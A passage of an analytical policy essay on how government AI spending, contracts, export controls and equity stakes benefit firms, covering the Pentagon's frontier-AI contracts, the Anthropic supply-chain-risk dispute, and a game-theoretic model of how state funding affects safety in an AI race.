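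The types of software that firms released also suggest that government data helped them commercially. Firms with data-rich contracts released more software for recognising faces in video, which needs especially large amounts of data. They also released more software for storing and moving data, so they had apparently learned to handle large collections. But this skill explained little of the commercial gain, most of which seems to have come from the images themselves or from the programs trained on them.

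This is careful work, and it makes a good case that the data helped, but it has limits. Camera counts measure only indirectly what a firm received. The program that sorted software by customer had a median accuracy of 72%, although stricter sorting gave similar results. Product counts also don't measure profit.

The comparison also leaves out any benefit that both kinds of contract share. Firms with data-scarce contracts still released 5.8 more commercial products, three quarters of the increase at firms with data-rich contracts. Money, reputation and the fact that growing firms win contracts may each explain some of that increase, but the study wasn't designed to measure how much.

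Beraja and colleagues note that giving data to particular companies, while benefiting them, could discourage competitors from entering the market. An earlier version of the paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), also warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may distort innovation, draw resources away from other uses and infringe on civil liberties.

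### Whether general-purpose models would gain as much

Facial recognition needs one kind of data, and the Chinese police had far more of it than any company. A general-purpose model learns from an enormous variety of text, code and images, much of it from the internet, so one government archive would usually add less. Even in China, the finding may not apply much beyond facial recognition. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) accepts the finding but says that institutional and technical obstacles have kept the state from sharing data efficiently with companies in other sectors.

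Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle in a state AGI programme. A Chinese firm could reuse software trained on police video because the finished product doesn't reveal the video. But a language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so a government would be reckless to let a company train its public chatbot on classified reports. The company would have to keep a separate copy of the model for the government, and its commercial product would benefit only from any general methods its engineers had learned.

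Government data could still be valuable where nobody else has a substitute. Beraja and colleagues suggest health records and satellite images as examples. Another possibility is difficult, realistic tasks with expert-checked answers, which companies need to find where their models fail. A few hundred of these might be more useful to a developer than another million web pages. The Pentagon has offered something similar to four American companies.

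### The Pentagon's four contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. On 14 July it announced similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) said the purpose was to speed up the department's adoption of advanced AI.

The $200 million is a ceiling on what the Pentagon could spend. When it signed OpenAI's contract, it committed $1,999,998, or 1% of the total, according to a notice from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It may have committed much more since. The procurement-data site HigherGov (2025) lists another agreement, from October 2025, in which US Cyber Command committed the full $3.5 million to OpenAI at once.

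The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on over 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to combat. Besides paying them, the Pentagon could give them test datasets for military tasks, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. It hoped the exchange would help refine the companies' most advanced models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The documents list what the companies were allowed to receive, so they don't prove that any of it improved a commercial model.

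The companies also brief the Pentagon on where AI is heading, comment on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future products, so they influence what it will want next. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the companies' forecasts so far have tended to emphasise risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race.

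In 2026 the Pentagon moved its AI work from prototypes to classified networks. It signed follow-up agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not with Anthropic, which had refused to allow some military uses. A February amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combat commands. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon didn't answer a question about the financial terms (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*).

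An engineer who spends a year at a military headquarters will learn which tasks the model fails at and why analysts stop trusting it. She can't take classified documents back to the office, but she will remember, for example, that the model loses track of long reports. This may be the most plausible way for government contracts to improve commercial products, but it is almost impossible to measure from outside.

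### What the Pentagon's approval is worth

Hospitals and banks can't easily check whether an AI system is reliable and secure, but if the Pentagon uses it, they may assume that somebody competent has checked. Small technology firms seem to benefit from this kind of assumption, since Howell and her colleagues found that winning an open Air Force award made a firm much more likely to attract venture capital.

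It isn't clear whether the Pentagon checked the four companies' models before signing the contracts. DefenseScoop asked its AI office whether and how it had vetted them, and got a general answer about the contracts' purpose. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf pointed out that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these awards did. The 2025 contracts are therefore poor evidence of the models' quality. Permission to run on classified networks should be better evidence, at least of security, although a secure system can still give bad advice.

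The approval probably helps little-known companies most, since a company like OpenAI hardly needs an introduction to investors. When Reflection AI signed its agreement in May, it hadn't released a model and was reportedly seeking investment at a $25 billion valuation, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. An agreement with the Pentagon might reassure investors who have no product to examine.

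### Selling the same product twice

The companies quickly offered their products to the rest of the government. OpenAI launched "OpenAI for Government" in the same month as its contract (OpenAI, 2025). TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI* reported that xAI launched "Grok for Government", a version of its chatbot, on the day of the July announcement, and that any agency could buy it through a federal purchasing list.

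These products moved from the commercial market into government, the reverse of what happened with chips in the 1960s. So far there is little public evidence of features moving from government work into commercial products. The Pentagon added items to the contracts as the work went on, but it redacted the descriptions. Banks and hospitals would probably want some of the features an army needs, such as the ability to run software on an isolated network or control exactly who can see which document.

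Other military requirements have no obvious civilian market. One contract document asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines a request. A company couldn't safely sell such a model to the public. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

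### Which firms notice the government's money

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is near $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). If that is right, the contract's $200 million ceiling is less than 0.3% of a year's revenue, or half that share when spread over the contract's two years. The government bought every chip sold in 1962, so manufacturers depended on its orders for the volume they needed to learn to make chips more cheaply. OpenAI's paying customers already give it all the volume it needs to spread its costs, and another $200 million won't make its models noticeably cheaper to run.

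The benefits that could matter to a company of OpenAI's size are those that don't depend on the size of the payment. A set of expert-checked test problems or a reputation for security among banks could be worth more than the contract itself, or very little. The Chinese firms were far smaller. Those that won public security contracts first had an average capital of about $26 million, so a single contract could change what they were able to build.

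The federal government's AI spending looks larger in total. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion, with a potential value of $91.8 billion if they used every contract in full. The Defense Department accounted for nearly 99% of the potential value. The committed money comes to about $3 billion a year, spread over many suppliers, though large, established firms now hold most of the value. These totals are approximate because searching contract descriptions for a phrase misses some AI work and includes some that is barely AI.

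Defence specialists depend on the government far more than OpenAI does. Palantir, for example, earned more than half of its 2024 revenue from government customers. It built its first software for intelligence agencies and later sold similar tools for combining data to manufacturers and banks. This is a much clearer example of reselling government work than any frontier developer offers. Palantir can also profit from models it didn't build. Before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, military users mostly reached Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot.

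Cloud providers are also well placed, because the Pentagon pays them whichever model it prefers. Under the May agreements, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply computing as well as software. In 2022 the Pentagon had already chosen those three and Google to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion by 2028. That is substantial for a government contract but small compared with what these companies spend on data centres.

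Chip makers could gain the most if Congress approved the administration's largest requests, because much of the Pentagon's $46 billion for AI infrastructure and the intelligence agencies' $9 billion would go toward advanced chips. Chips are already scarce, so orders that large would at first mostly raise chip prices.

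## What firms gain without a contract, and what the state takes in return

A company can profit from a government's fear of losing to China without selling the government anything. Lenders may charge it less interest because they expect the state to rescue it, and officials may shield it from regulation, help it get electricity or introduce it to foreign customers. Little of this appears in a budget, though some of it may be worth more than the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers. The US government has also started asking for something in return. It has taken shares in companies, demanded a cut of chip sales to China, and punished a developer that wouldn't accept its terms.

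### A rescue that nobody has promised

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a business conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for investment in data centres. According to Storyboard18, she said a federal guarantee could lower the company's borrowing costs and let it take on more debt against its equity. She also said the government viewed AI as a national strategic asset.

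OpenAI and the Trump administration rejected the idea within about a day. Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, announced that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He added that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would replace any that failed. Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) quotes both posts. Officials also told reporters privately that the administration was not considering the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. However, the company had asked for data centres to qualify for federal manufacturing incentives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances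 OpenAI from data center bailout talk*.

A guarantee can lower borrowing costs even if nobody has promised it. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a year. Lenders could earn 4% on government bonds instead. They think the developer has a 10% chance of failing, in which case they would get back half of what they lent. They will ask for an interest rate r at which the loan pays as much on average as the bonds:

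0.90 × (1 + r) + 0.10 × 0.50 = 1.04

The rate is 10%. Now suppose the lenders come to believe that if the developer failed, there would be an even chance of the government paying its debts in full. Their chance of a loss falls to 5%:

0.95 × (1 + r) + 0.05 × 0.50 = 1.04

The interest rate falls to about 6.8%, which saves the developer about $316 million, although the government has signed nothing. If the lenders are right about the odds, taxpayers now have a 5% chance of having to pay $5.7 billion, an expected cost of about $284 million.

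An implicit guarantee also encourages risk-taking. Suppose the developer can spend its $10 billion on a data centre that will certainly be worth $11.5 billion in a year, or on a gamble with a 60% chance of being worth $16 billion and a 40% chance of being worth $2 billion. The gamble is worth only $10.4 billion on average. Lenders who expected to bear the loss would demand the entire $16 billion if it succeeded, so the shareholders would choose the data centre, repay $10.4 billion and keep $1.1 billion. But if lenders were certain of a rescue, they would charge 4% for the gamble too. The shareholders would make $5.6 billion if it succeeded and lose nothing if it failed. On average they would gain about $3.4 billion at the taxpayers' expense.

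Lenders may still expect government support despite Sacks's denial. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that finance American mortgages, told investors for decades that the government did not guarantee their securities. Investors still lent to them at rates almost as low as the Treasury's, and in September 2008 the government took both companies over. They drew about $190 billion from the Treasury and have since paid it more than that in dividends.

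Sacks's argument that the country has five developers is more persuasive than his promise. If one failed because its models were bad, its customers could switch and somebody would buy its chips. But the developers could get into trouble together, for instance if demand for AI fell well short of what they had built for. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that no technology company is "too big to fail" and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Failure is normal for start-ups that owe their investors nothing if they fail, but a company that borrows for data centres has lenders. These may include banks and insurers, which governments have found much harder to let fail.

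Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thinks the companies are counting on this. She accused them of planning to "take on enough debt, make enough risky bets, and then demand a taxpayer bailout" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). Two months later she accepted that loan guarantees and tax credits were useful for supporting critical industries, but objected to taxpayers carrying the risk while executives and investors got rich (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). With an open guarantee, the government can charge a fee and limit how much the firm borrows, but with an implicit one it cannot do either without admitting that the guarantee exists.

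Nobody can observe what lenders would charge OpenAI if they were certain the state would let it fail, so the size of any saving from an expected rescue is unknown. That expectation probably grows whenever the government buys into a technology company or calls it vital to the nation.

### Fewer rules and faster power

Competition with China is also a standard argument against regulating developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules would hold American companies back. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the firms gained the Justice Department's support in litigation, and how much they eventually save depends on the courts.

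Some developers support some regulation. Anthropic, for example, supported a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. A company that already takes a precaution loses nothing, and may gain, when the law requires its competitors to take it too.

Help with land and electricity is easier to value. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and invited companies to build data centres and power plants on them. When Sacks ruled out a bailout, he said the government did want to make permitting and power generation easier.

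Delay is expensive for these companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company had chips it couldn't plug in, because it lacked finished buildings close to power. If $10 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, each six-month delay wastes $1 billion. A permit that arrives six months earlier could therefore be worth five times the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Other people may pay for part of that gain, because households and factories are likely to face higher bills if a data centre on the same grid takes electricity that was already scarce.

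### National champions

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would soon name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions". Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to be among them (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). The benefits could include faster export licences, support for operations abroad and access to federal financing (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*).

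Later that month, the Commerce Department announced that it had selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the leaders. The article confirms only one of the five companies in the Wall Street Journal's report, Microsoft.

The groups belong to an export programme that Trump ordered in July 2025. The programme had received 78 applications by the summer of 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Each group must offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The government presumes the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States.

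The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) offers introductions to foreign officials, priority in licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders, but it doesn't guarantee licences or loans. These terms are less generous than the phrase "national champion" suggests. The document uses "National Champion Enterprises" to mean foreign companies, which may supply part of a package for their own country.

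Introductions could still help, because a foreign ministry choosing between American and Chinese suppliers may want to know that the US government supports the deal. Governments can also approve very large sales. In November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). But faster licensing is valuable only because exporters need licences, and the department had just extended that requirement.

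### Who gains from export controls

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, which helps American developers by leaving their Chinese competitors with less compute. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Chinese companies could get around the ban by renting the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in China. It exempts recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where smuggling to China is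 a particular concern.

That requirement doesn't apply to companies headquartered in the United States if they report on what they ship. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also warns of immediate disruption for foreign chip designers that can't obtain "authorized" status under the rule, notably those in Israel. A measure against China thus protects American cloud companies and chip designers from competitors in countries that aren't adversaries.

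The export controls have reduced Nvidia's sales. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened so that it could sell it in China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. The controls reduce Nvidia's revenue less while chips are scarce, because it can sell much of its supply to other customers. In the long run it may lose more, since the controls leave Huawei and other Chinese chip makers with little American competition in their home market.

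The government then began charging for access to that market. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. On $10 billion of sales, Washington would collect $2.5 billion and Nvidia would keep $7.5 billion before costs, compared with nothing under a ban. Nvidia welcomed the decision. Fox Business' *Trump greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China, touts 25% US share* quotes Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, on why America needed to return to the Chinese market.

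American developers have less reason to be pleased, because each H200 that reaches a Chinese laboratory reduces their advantage. The arrangement is also hard to justify as a security measure. A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make the chips any less dangerous in Chinese hands, and there was little reason to restrict them if they weren't dangerous. The legal basis for taking a share is doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government also now has a financial reason to approve sales that it used to consider a threat.

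### The government as a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel's shares rose over the following year, and at one point the holding was worth $61 billion. By late October 2026 it had fallen to about $41 billion, still a paper gain of $32 billion.

Intel was already due to receive most of that $8.9 billion as grants under a 2022 law to support American chip making. The government turned the grants into a share purchase, so Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to get for free. Other shareholders now own a smaller part of the company, so the public's gain came largely at their expense. The deal may have compensated them if it raised the share price, for example by convincing customers that Washington wouldn't let Intel collapse. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a month later, but nobody can say how much the government's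 involvement influenced that decision.

The Intel deal is one of 43 the administration has announced that involve shares or warrants (rights to obtain shares later), according to a Wall Street Journal count in an article carried by Mint. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the total at about $30 billion. Fourteen of the deals are in chips, at least 16 are in metals, minerals and other materials, and nine are in quantum computing. IBM is to receive $1 billion towards a factory for quantum chips and will spend another $1 billion of its own. It also leads one of the new export groups.

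Analysts told the Journal that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations said that Washington has many dealmakers but nobody in charge of the whole portfolio. The government's $32 billion gain on Intel would disappear if the shares fell back to what it paid, and selling a holding that large would itself push the price down.

Other proposals would make the public a shareholder in AI developers. One would give the public a 5% stake in each leading developer, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 50%. Federal corporate income tax already takes 21 cents of each dollar of a company's taxable profit. A 5% stake would entitle the public to about 4 cents more, and a 50% stake to about 40 cents more.

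Shares would also give the public a claim on a developer's value, which the tax doesn't. A developer that spends everything it earns on computing pays little tax but can still be extremely valuable. If investors value it at $1 trillion, 5% is worth $50 billion, roughly ten times the $5 billion the federal government committed to the Genesis Mission. A public fund could hold the shares and pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska has done with some of its oil revenue since 1982.

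The two proposals differ greatly in who would control the companies. Other shareholders can outvote an owner of 5%. With 50% of the votes, the government could block any decision it disliked and would have a large say in who runs the company. It could use that power to delay a dangerous model, but it would lose money by doing so, which is a conflict of interest for a regulator. If the state buys the shares at the market price, taxpayers could lose their money. If it takes them without paying, it is taxing the present owners, and investors who fear a repeat will pay less for new shares. A 5% levy would probably have little effect on investment, but a 50% levy would have a much larger one, because the firms would need to raise far more money from investors who expected far less in return.

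### Free computing for Genesis

Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. Companies usually value credits at what they would charge a customer, so the gift may cost them much less than $2.4 billion. A credit for $100 of computing costs the company little more than electricity if the chips would otherwise be idle, but nearly the full $100 if paying customers are waiting for them. The companies currently have more demand than they can serve, so the donation will cost them much more if they honour it promptly than if they give scientists only leftover capacity.

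OpenAI pledged $200 million, the most its Pentagon contract could pay it. Any return on that gift will more likely come from future customers and goodwill than from the contract. A laboratory that spends two years writing software around one company's model will find it expensive to change supplier when the free credits run out. Federal agencies could reduce this risk by spreading the credits across several companies and insisting that scientists be able to move their data and software.

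### Orders a company can't refuse

The priority ratings that the US-China commission wanted for AI suppliers come from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also lets the president make companies accept government orders. Suppose a cloud provider has rented out all of its 100,000 chips, and the Pentagon places a priority order for 10,000. The provider still gets paid. Most of the harm falls on the customers who lose their chips, because the act protects companies that comply from being sued for the delay.

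The government can also use the act as a threat. According to press reports in February 2026, the Pentagon warned Anthropic that it might use the act to obtain its Claude models without the company's restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the negotiations broke down, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. That designation implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, although the earlier threat had implied that the military could not do without it.

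Hegseth announced the designation and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge could set aside only the designation under the defence procurement law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

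The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude and builds restrictions into it, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block something the military needed to do. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also found that the Pentagon made the designation in response to the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's public criticism, a finding that conflicts with the California ruling.

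The Pentagon has some reason to worry about discovering during an operation that a supplier has changed how a weapon or planning tool works. But that worry mainly justifies buying from someone else or insisting on a fixed copy of the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The law firm asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk too.

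Losing the contract, worth at most $200 million, probably hurts Anthropic less than the effect on defence contractors, which may have to report where they use Claude and stop using it in their work for the Pentagon. Some may find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had White House permission to keep using one of Anthropic's models.

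Other developers have also seen that refusing the government can lead to a supply-chain risk designation. In a filing quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials who served under both parties told the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also called the Pentagon's process a sham. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* states more neutrally that a law previously associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way.

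In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force unless the full court reverses this ruling too.

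### Are the companies buying favour?

A sceptic could say that firms benefit from much of what they give the state, because donating computing brings them customers and accepting the government as a shareholder brings them its protection. In a letter to the White House, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Warren points to the administration's close ties with AI executives and donors, including millions of dollars in contributions to Trump's new ballroom.

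One argument for these arrangements is that the public gets something of value. When a company prospers after receiving a government grant, its shareholders keep the profit, whereas the Intel deal has so far earned taxpayers several times what they paid. Free computing lets scientists do work that their research grants wouldn't cover.

Both can be true of the same deal, so the motives matter less than how much freedom officials have to reward their friends. They have a lot, because the export programme has no fixed scoring formula and the Commerce Secretary decides which groups serve the national interest. The president used social media to announce permission to sell H200 chips. Companies therefore have good reason not to offend these officials, even if nobody asks them for a favour.

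Still, donations don't reliably protect a firm. Anthropic pledged $150 million to Genesis in October 2026, and six weeks later the administration was opposing the company in court. The evidence also doesn't show that any company got onto the export list because of a gift. A stake or donation would be easier to defend if the government published its terms, offered them to every qualified firm and left licensing decisions about the firm involved to officials who had no part in the deal.

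### Which firms come out ahead

The big cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, probably gain the most. They need land, power and permits more than almost anyone else, and the new export rule favours them over local competitors in five countries. In return they have given Genesis some computing, a trivial amount next to their capital spending. They also have enough other customers to withstand a dispute with the US government.

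Intel gained too, because it was struggling when the government stepped in, though in hindsight its shareholders paid heavily for the help. It is less certain that Nvidia has gained overall. It benefits from faster data-centre construction and from deals like Qatar's, but it has lost much of the Chinese market to export controls, and the government wants a quarter of any H200 revenue it earns there.

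Frontier developers could gain or lose the most. Weaker Chinese competition, fewer state laws and cheaper loans could be worth billions to OpenAI, which depends on outside money to build data centres. But a developer's main asset is control over its own models, which the Pentagon challenged in Anthropic's case. Anthropic gets the same general benefits and has so far suffered the most in return. A 5% public stake would take back only part of these gains, while the 50% stake Sanders proposes would very likely leave the present owners worse off than if the government had never got involved.

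Small AI companies gain the least. They can join an export group, but only a firm with experience of selling abroad can lead one, and lenders do not expect the state to rescue them. They also rent their computing power, so if government programmes and the largest firms bid up the price of chips and electricity, small companies pay more and get nothing in return.

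## Whether state pursuit speeds up a race

Faster permits, lighter regulation and protection from Chinese competitors all help American companies build AI sooner. Whether they also speed up a race between countries depends on how other governments react, above all China's.

### The security dilemma

A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, who wrote the best-known account of it in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when a rival can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Tanks, for example, are hard to classify because they can be used to repel an invasion or to start one, whereas a fortress threatens only what is within range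 of its guns.

A rival's AI capabilities are particularly hard to judge. If the Pentagon got its $46 billion of computing, Chinese analysts could watch the buildings go up but would have to guess whether the chips inside were, for example, handling logistics or training a system to find Chinese submarines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was behind.

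It's less clear that AI would favour the attacker. Some analysts worry that it could locate a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving that country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had devised them. Rendall and his co-authors reply that a government that wrongly feared a first strike could still be quick to shoot in a crisis.

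*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a study that found that most arms races make conflict more likely, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals do not. A race to invent a dangerous technology adds another risk, because one side's accident could harm everybody.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of that risk, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

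A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the follower overtake. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the follower, which can therefore expect (1 − e) × s. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and then it can expect about s − d. It will accept defeat as long as

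(1 − e) × s ≥ s − d

This simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader can set safety as high as d/e, or choose complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and his co-authors state the same result and explain that beyond this point the follower's gain from winning wouldn't make up for the extra risk.

### Adding public money

A state programme could change both the leader's lead (d) and enmity (e), although the model includes neither governments nor money. Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.2 and e is 0.5. The leader can then stay ahead with a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower's expected payoff would be almost 0.4 from winning and only 0.3 from accepting defeat, so it would overtake.

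Now a government gives the leader enough money to double its lead to 0.4. If nothing else changed, safety would double too. But the government justified the money by calling the race a matter of national survival, and the follower's government now sees defeat as subjugation. Enmity rises to 1, which brings safety back to 0.4. Then the follower's government matches the spending, the lead shrinks back to 0.2, and safety falls to 0.2.

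| Situation | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Safety (d/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any public money | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Public money doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| National rivalry doubles enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The rival matches the spending | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

By the last row, two governments have funded the race, the gap between the teams is unchanged from the start, and the chance of disaster has risen by a third. In the model, public money makes the race safer only if it increases the lead proportionally more than it increases enmity, and only while the rival can't catch up.

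The US government spends a tiny amount on AI compared with American companies, so its spending probably adds little to their lead over China. Speeches that present AI as a matter of survival cost nothing and could raise enmity a lot. If the model is even roughly right, the way officials talk about the Genesis Mission may affect the race more than its budget.

The number of teams also affects how close the race is. If each team's capability is a random draw from the same range, the leader's average advantage over the second-best team is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. A government therefore usually makes the race more dangerous by setting up a new competitor and safer by persuading existing ones to merge.

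### What the model leaves out

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or a lead on these scales. Armstrong and his co-authors also list several simplifications. For example, every team has the same enmity towards every other, and the teams settle on their final choices at once, whereas real rivals would react to each other over years.

A more serious flaw, at least for superintelligence, is the model's assumption that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Nobody yet knows how to do this, so a developer with an enormous lead could take every known precaution and still cause a disaster.

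The model also leaves out most of what governments do apart from paying for things. A government could require the same precautions of every company in its territory, which would stop domestic competitors from undercutting one another, or pay for research that made precautions less of a burden. The model links speed to safety, because a team that skips precautions finishes sooner, but it can't show whether a programme would bring superintelligence forward by a month or a decade.

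People seem to behave somewhat as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simple game in which unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done, so appetite for risk alone doesn't explain the results. But the results may not apply to governments, because participants risked very little, and a government deciding whether to delay a weapon has advisers, laws and voters to consider.

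### When catching up makes a race safer

In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a bigger lead never increases the danger, because a follower that is far enough behind gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a lead can be dangerous if the follower has a chance of winning by acting immediately. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better.

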